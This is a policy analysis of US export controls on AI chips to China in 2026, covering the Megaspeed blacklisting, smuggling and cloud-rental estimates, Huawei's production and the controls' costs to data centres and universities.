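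BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It named seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will apply a presumption of denial.

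BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. This is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that prosecutors would need for a criminal conviction, and BIS did not claim to have proved that any chips reached a forbidden user. One of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

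The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A supplier can act much faster than a government because it can refuse a customer on suspicion alone, but its refusal stops only its own sales, while the Entity List binds all sellers, including firms that deal in used servers. Neither measure recovers chips that a company already has.

### Did Commerce hold the inquiry back?

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce stopped investigating Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agents on the case. In August 2025 the lawyer, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents and said that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler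 had instructed the agents to keep handling the case according to the rules. Some officials still thought the contact could compromise the case, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

This account relies on unnamed officials and does not establish that the emails caused the pause. Agencies often step back when prosecutors open a criminal case, partly so that two teams don't question the same witnesses. The joint statement fits that explanation. But the departments said they were correcting inaccurate reports and did not specify which ones, so they have not really answered the Times.

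Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint about the Entity List is harder to answer. He said on 13 November that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press report. State and Defense sit on the committee that decides on listings, along with Commerce, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The criminal investigation does not fully explain the delay, because BIS listed the company while the investigation was still open. Secrecy is not a convincing reason either, because Megaspeed had known of the government's interest since the June 2025 visit.

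The Commerce and Justice Departments said they were commenting on an open investigation because of the public attention. BIS filed the Entity List rule on 23 November.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that he had failed to protect national security, in a letter published in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*.

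### Prosecutions in the United States

American prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. The departments did not say how many defendants had been convicted or how many chips the cases involved.

The departments also said that Commerce's fines had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, but gave no amounts. This comparison covers all export cases, so a few large settlements over other goods could explain much of the increase.

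The number of charges is a poor guide to how well the checks work, because prosecutors can act only on cases that someone has noticed. More charges could mean more smuggling, better detection or more effort on enforcement. Charges also have little immediate effect on defendants who stay in countries that won't extradite them.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who break its own laws, often by lying about what they are buying or where it will go. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers. These offences each carry up to 20 years in prison.

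A buyer might commit this kind of fraud by promising a supplier that it will keep servers it already plans to resell. Customer screening can therefore be useful even if the seller can't verify the buyer's answers, because the police may later be able to use a false answer as evidence.

But they still have to prove that it was false, and the records they need may be abroad. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that Supermicro, an American server maker, had provided only limited cooperation. Singapore first asked the American authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and has repeated the request several times, also with limited results. The United States may be protecting its own investigation, but it can hardly expect Singapore to stop diversion through Singaporean territory without sharing American suppliers' records with its police.

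Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the inquiry into Megaspeed would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The six people still under investigation have all been outside Singapore since the case began.

In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for high-performance AI chips of American origin that leave the country or pass through it. The ministry used a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires a company to give at least 30 days' notice if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse goods that are not on Malaysia's ordinary control list.

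Malaysia requires a permit to export these chips, so its customs officers can stop a shipment of H100s to Guangzhou under Malaysian law rather than American law. The permit does not cover chips that stay in the country. A Malaysian university would not need a permit to give its servers to another Malaysian university, although it would need an American licence. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur would not need a permit to rent its GPUs to a company in Beijing.

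## What have the controls achieved, and at what cost?

The controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers without stopping them from training strong models. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that by most estimates the United States has seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, but American labs lead Chinese ones by only six to nine months. The controls explain only part of the computing gap, because Chinese companies also invest much less in AI.

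The costs are harder to measure. Nvidia has lost sales in China, where Huawei now faces less competition, and data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

### The gap in computing power

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100.

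Like TPP, H100-equivalents don't account for memory. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips amounted to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so Chinese buyers paid roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent, far more than an actual H100 costs. They were probably paying for the H20's fast memory.

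The broadest estimate of the gap between American and Chinese computing power comes from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so trade data show roughly where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of computing power since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips China made itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

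The American share of the world's AI computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's data. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was a little over half as powerful as the world average.

These figures show where the chips are, not who uses them. If ByteDance rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips count as Malaysian.

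Even without the controls, China's lower spending on AI could account for most of its gap in computing power with the United States. China's AI investment is 15% to 20% of the American level, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, and its share of computing power is about 14% of the American share. But the controls may also be holding down investment, since Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. The comparison is rough because the investment figure is for the current build-out and the computing figure is from 2022.

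### How many chips reached China illegally?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, these chips would make up about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI worked this out in two ways and combined the results. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. It then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

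Chips smuggled = chips in reported cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 300,000 reached China, and investigators and journalists detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled would be 600,000. At a detection rate of 80%, it would be about 190,000, and at 10%, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers detection rates across that whole range, which is the main reason its estimate is so wide. Its full model gives a median of about 530,000 by this method.

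Two unproven cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the chips Epoch AI lists. In one, American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining GPUs, roughly 50,000, could be in China or in places Nvidia did not check.

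Epoch AI's second method multiplies the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000. Some of the same chips probably appear in both methods, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Other estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

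Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all smuggled AI servers, it would amount to about 107,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

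C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments, worth just $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mentioned, so its total is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

### How much Chinese training uses American chips?

Renting may have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did, but nobody outside the industry knows how much they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end is about equal to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. American cloud companies account for around 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and the range is based on how much of that could be available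 to Chinese customers after American labs have rented what they need.

BIS seems to have lacked a good figure too. In August 2026 it was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). It restricted the practice three months later.

No reliable figure exists for the share of Chinese training that runs on American chips. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei later overtook Nvidia as the leading source, at least by rated speed, while official Nvidia exports to China were paused (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

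The reported cases of DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance suggest that most of the leading Chinese models have depended at least partly on American chips. In 2025 Epoch AI described Huawei's chips as prone to defects and divided among many developers, both of which make large training runs difficult.

### What the shortage has done to Chinese developers

The clearest evidence that overseas chips matter is a report about Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the time between releases depends mainly on computing power, this would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power comes from abroad.

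That is a worst-case forecast. The November rule lets BIS approve large rentals and does not restrict smaller ones, so Moonshot may not lose everything. The sources could also have reasons to exaggerate the damage.

Another developer, Z.AI, has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source told The Business Times that the new computing restrictions could delay the model until 2027, but blamed the existing delay partly on American companies' efforts to stop distillation. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves some of the work of learning the same things from scratch. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that it could undercut the chip controls. American companies are now blocking distillation just as the government is restricting rentals, so it will be hard to tell which measure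 caused any later slowdown.

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan cited DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a model compares each word with a selection of earlier words instead of all of them. Z.AI has adopted this method, and Moonshot has a different one that handles up to a million tokens at much lower cost. The chip shortage probably encouraged this work, but American companies can use efficient methods too, and they have more chips.

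Several Chinese executives have said the chip shortage is real. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that supports strict controls, quoted the remark.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can compete despite having so few chips because it can give enough of them to a few important projects. The shortage mainly limits how many companies can compete, how many models they can train at once and how many users they can serve. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that China could match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 GPUs, while being far behind overall.

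This becomes more difficult as training runs grow. RAND estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 B200s, and CSIS expected a single leading model to need millions of GPUs by 2030 if trends continued. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

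### Is renting safer than owning?

Renting a cluster gives a rival less than owning one, because the operator can cut off access. A cluster that the rival owned in Beijing would keep working for years after relations broke down. But a renter keeps any model it has already trained.

The effect of cutting off a Chinese company's access to rented GPUs depends on what it uses them for. If it runs a chatbot on them, it loses that capacity as soon as the operator closes its account. A company that rents them for training keeps its existing model and loses only the ability to train the next one. That is still a serious loss when developers release major models every six months, because the existing model will soon be out of date. Moonshot's forecast shows that losing access would hurt, and also how much the access has been helping.

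The argument that the United States can monitor the computing power its rivals rent is mostly theoretical for now. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that the government can't know how China is using computing power without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers. The November rule partly does this for overseas data centres.

The two sides also tend to compare renting with different alternatives. Renting is clearly better for the United States than customers buying smuggled chips, but worse than customers going without. Without rentals, both would probably happen. Moonshot expects to slow down, but the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300s had already risen to $2.8 million by early November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). By then, Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota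 on partners that rented out its chips abroad.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates the gap in computing power between the United States and Chinese companies under two scenarios. In one, Chinese companies rent from large American cloud companies. In the other, the United States enforces strict controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows estimated US computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use at home and abroad.

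| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If total American computing power were the same in both scenarios, strict controls would leave Chinese companies with about 40% less computing power in 2027. Rhodium Group thinks either policy would first have to stop smuggling and unregulated renting, because customers with those options have little reason to accept supervision. It expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

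### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia has long argued that the controls help its Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until he resigned in November 2026, called them "a failure" at a press conference in Taipei in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He and his allies argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant when it could have stayed dependent on American chips.

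Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

But those 1.5 million chips are equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that this share will fall to 2% in 2027, even on aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production. David Feith, another supporter of strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make just 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

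Huawei's main problem in 2026 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI found that Huawei had relied heavily on foreign parts, including processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. It expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This weakens Huang's argument, at least for the next few years, because extra customers can't help Huawei much if it lacks the parts to make more chips, though they do give it money to invest.

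The performance gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, it calculates that the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but that the two may be equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. A customer that mainly runs models might therefore find the Huawei chip good value, despite its less mature software.

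It's also unclear that selling more Nvidia chips would keep China dependent on them. Beijing restricted H20 imports after the United States allowed sales to resume in 2025, and it later delayed H200 imports. The Institute for Progress argues that selling H200s would add to China's supply while doing little to slow its chipmaking. China's policy supports that view, because the government can reserve part of the market for Huawei whatever Washington does.

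If Huang is right that strict controls would turn slow growth in Chinese chipmaking into fast growth, Rhodium Group's figures put the American advantage in 2030 at fivefold, the same as under renting with slow growth. Strict controls would give the United States a larger advantage in 2027 but leave China with a stronger chip industry after 2030.

Which of these matters more depends on how quickly AI will start to improve itself. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls as believing that models may soon build their successors, and that the United States therefore has only a short time to use its advantage. They also argue that the United States could risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slowed too. Huang's side expects more ordinary progress, which would make a lead in 2027 less valuable and the Chinese market more valuable.

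As for lost sales, $18 billion of H20s shows that the Chinese market is large. The Institute for Progress argues that when factories can't meet world demand, selling chips to China leaves fewer for other buyers. In that case, Nvidia loses little revenue from the controls. This argument is good during a shortage, but it won't hold if supply catches up.

### Countries, universities and charities

Data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia have invested partly because they expected Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the Diffusion Rule would damage the business case for operators with large projects in places like Johor (Malaysia), India, Brazil and the Middle East. It also said the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much, because American cloud companies would take a larger share. The exclusion for American companies in the November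 2026 rule could have a similar effect in Malaysia.

The price of renting a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times, which also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients. The fall is modest and other things affect the price, but it is what one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving.

The host governments have tried to cooperate without fully adopting American policy. When Malaysia introduced its permit for AI chip exports in 2025, its trade ministry said it opposed attempts to get around export controls. It has since planned to warn data centres about the companies that BIS blacklisted. Singapore will act against fraud on its territory, but only under its own laws. Neither government has banned Chinese companies from renting chips.

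Pacific Forum calls Malaysia a hub of "compute neutrality", where legal Chinese investment exists alongside smuggling. Supporters of strict controls can fairly point out that some of the diversion takes place in such countries. But a Malaysian hospital that had no part in the diversion now also needs a licence to get a single GPU server.

A company buying 10,000 GPUs can spread the cost of an export lawyer over the whole order, while a university or charity receiving one donated server faces many of the same export-control questions. The donor may find it easier to choose a recipient in another country. Nobody would record that as a refusal, so the number of rejected licences would understate the controls' effect.

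The usual reply is that donors can still apply for a licence, or give computing time instead. Computing time works well for many researchers, since a few GPUs' worth is far below the threshold in the November rule. It's less helpful for a university that has a poor internet connection or wants to teach students to run a cluster. A university can also keep using an old server for as long as it can repair it, while donated time runs out.

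The burden on hardware donors will probably grow. The retired supercomputers that went to African universities had processors far too weak to fall under the chip controls. Owners will start retiring H100s in large numbers within a few years, and the chips' TPP won't fall with age. Unless BIS raises its thresholds, South Africa's computing centre could need a licence to give a ten-year-old H100 to a university in Zimbabwe.

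A small allowance would solve much of this problem at little risk. If BIS let 1,000 vetted universities and charities each receive one server with eight H100s, the total would be 8,000 chips, about 1% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025.
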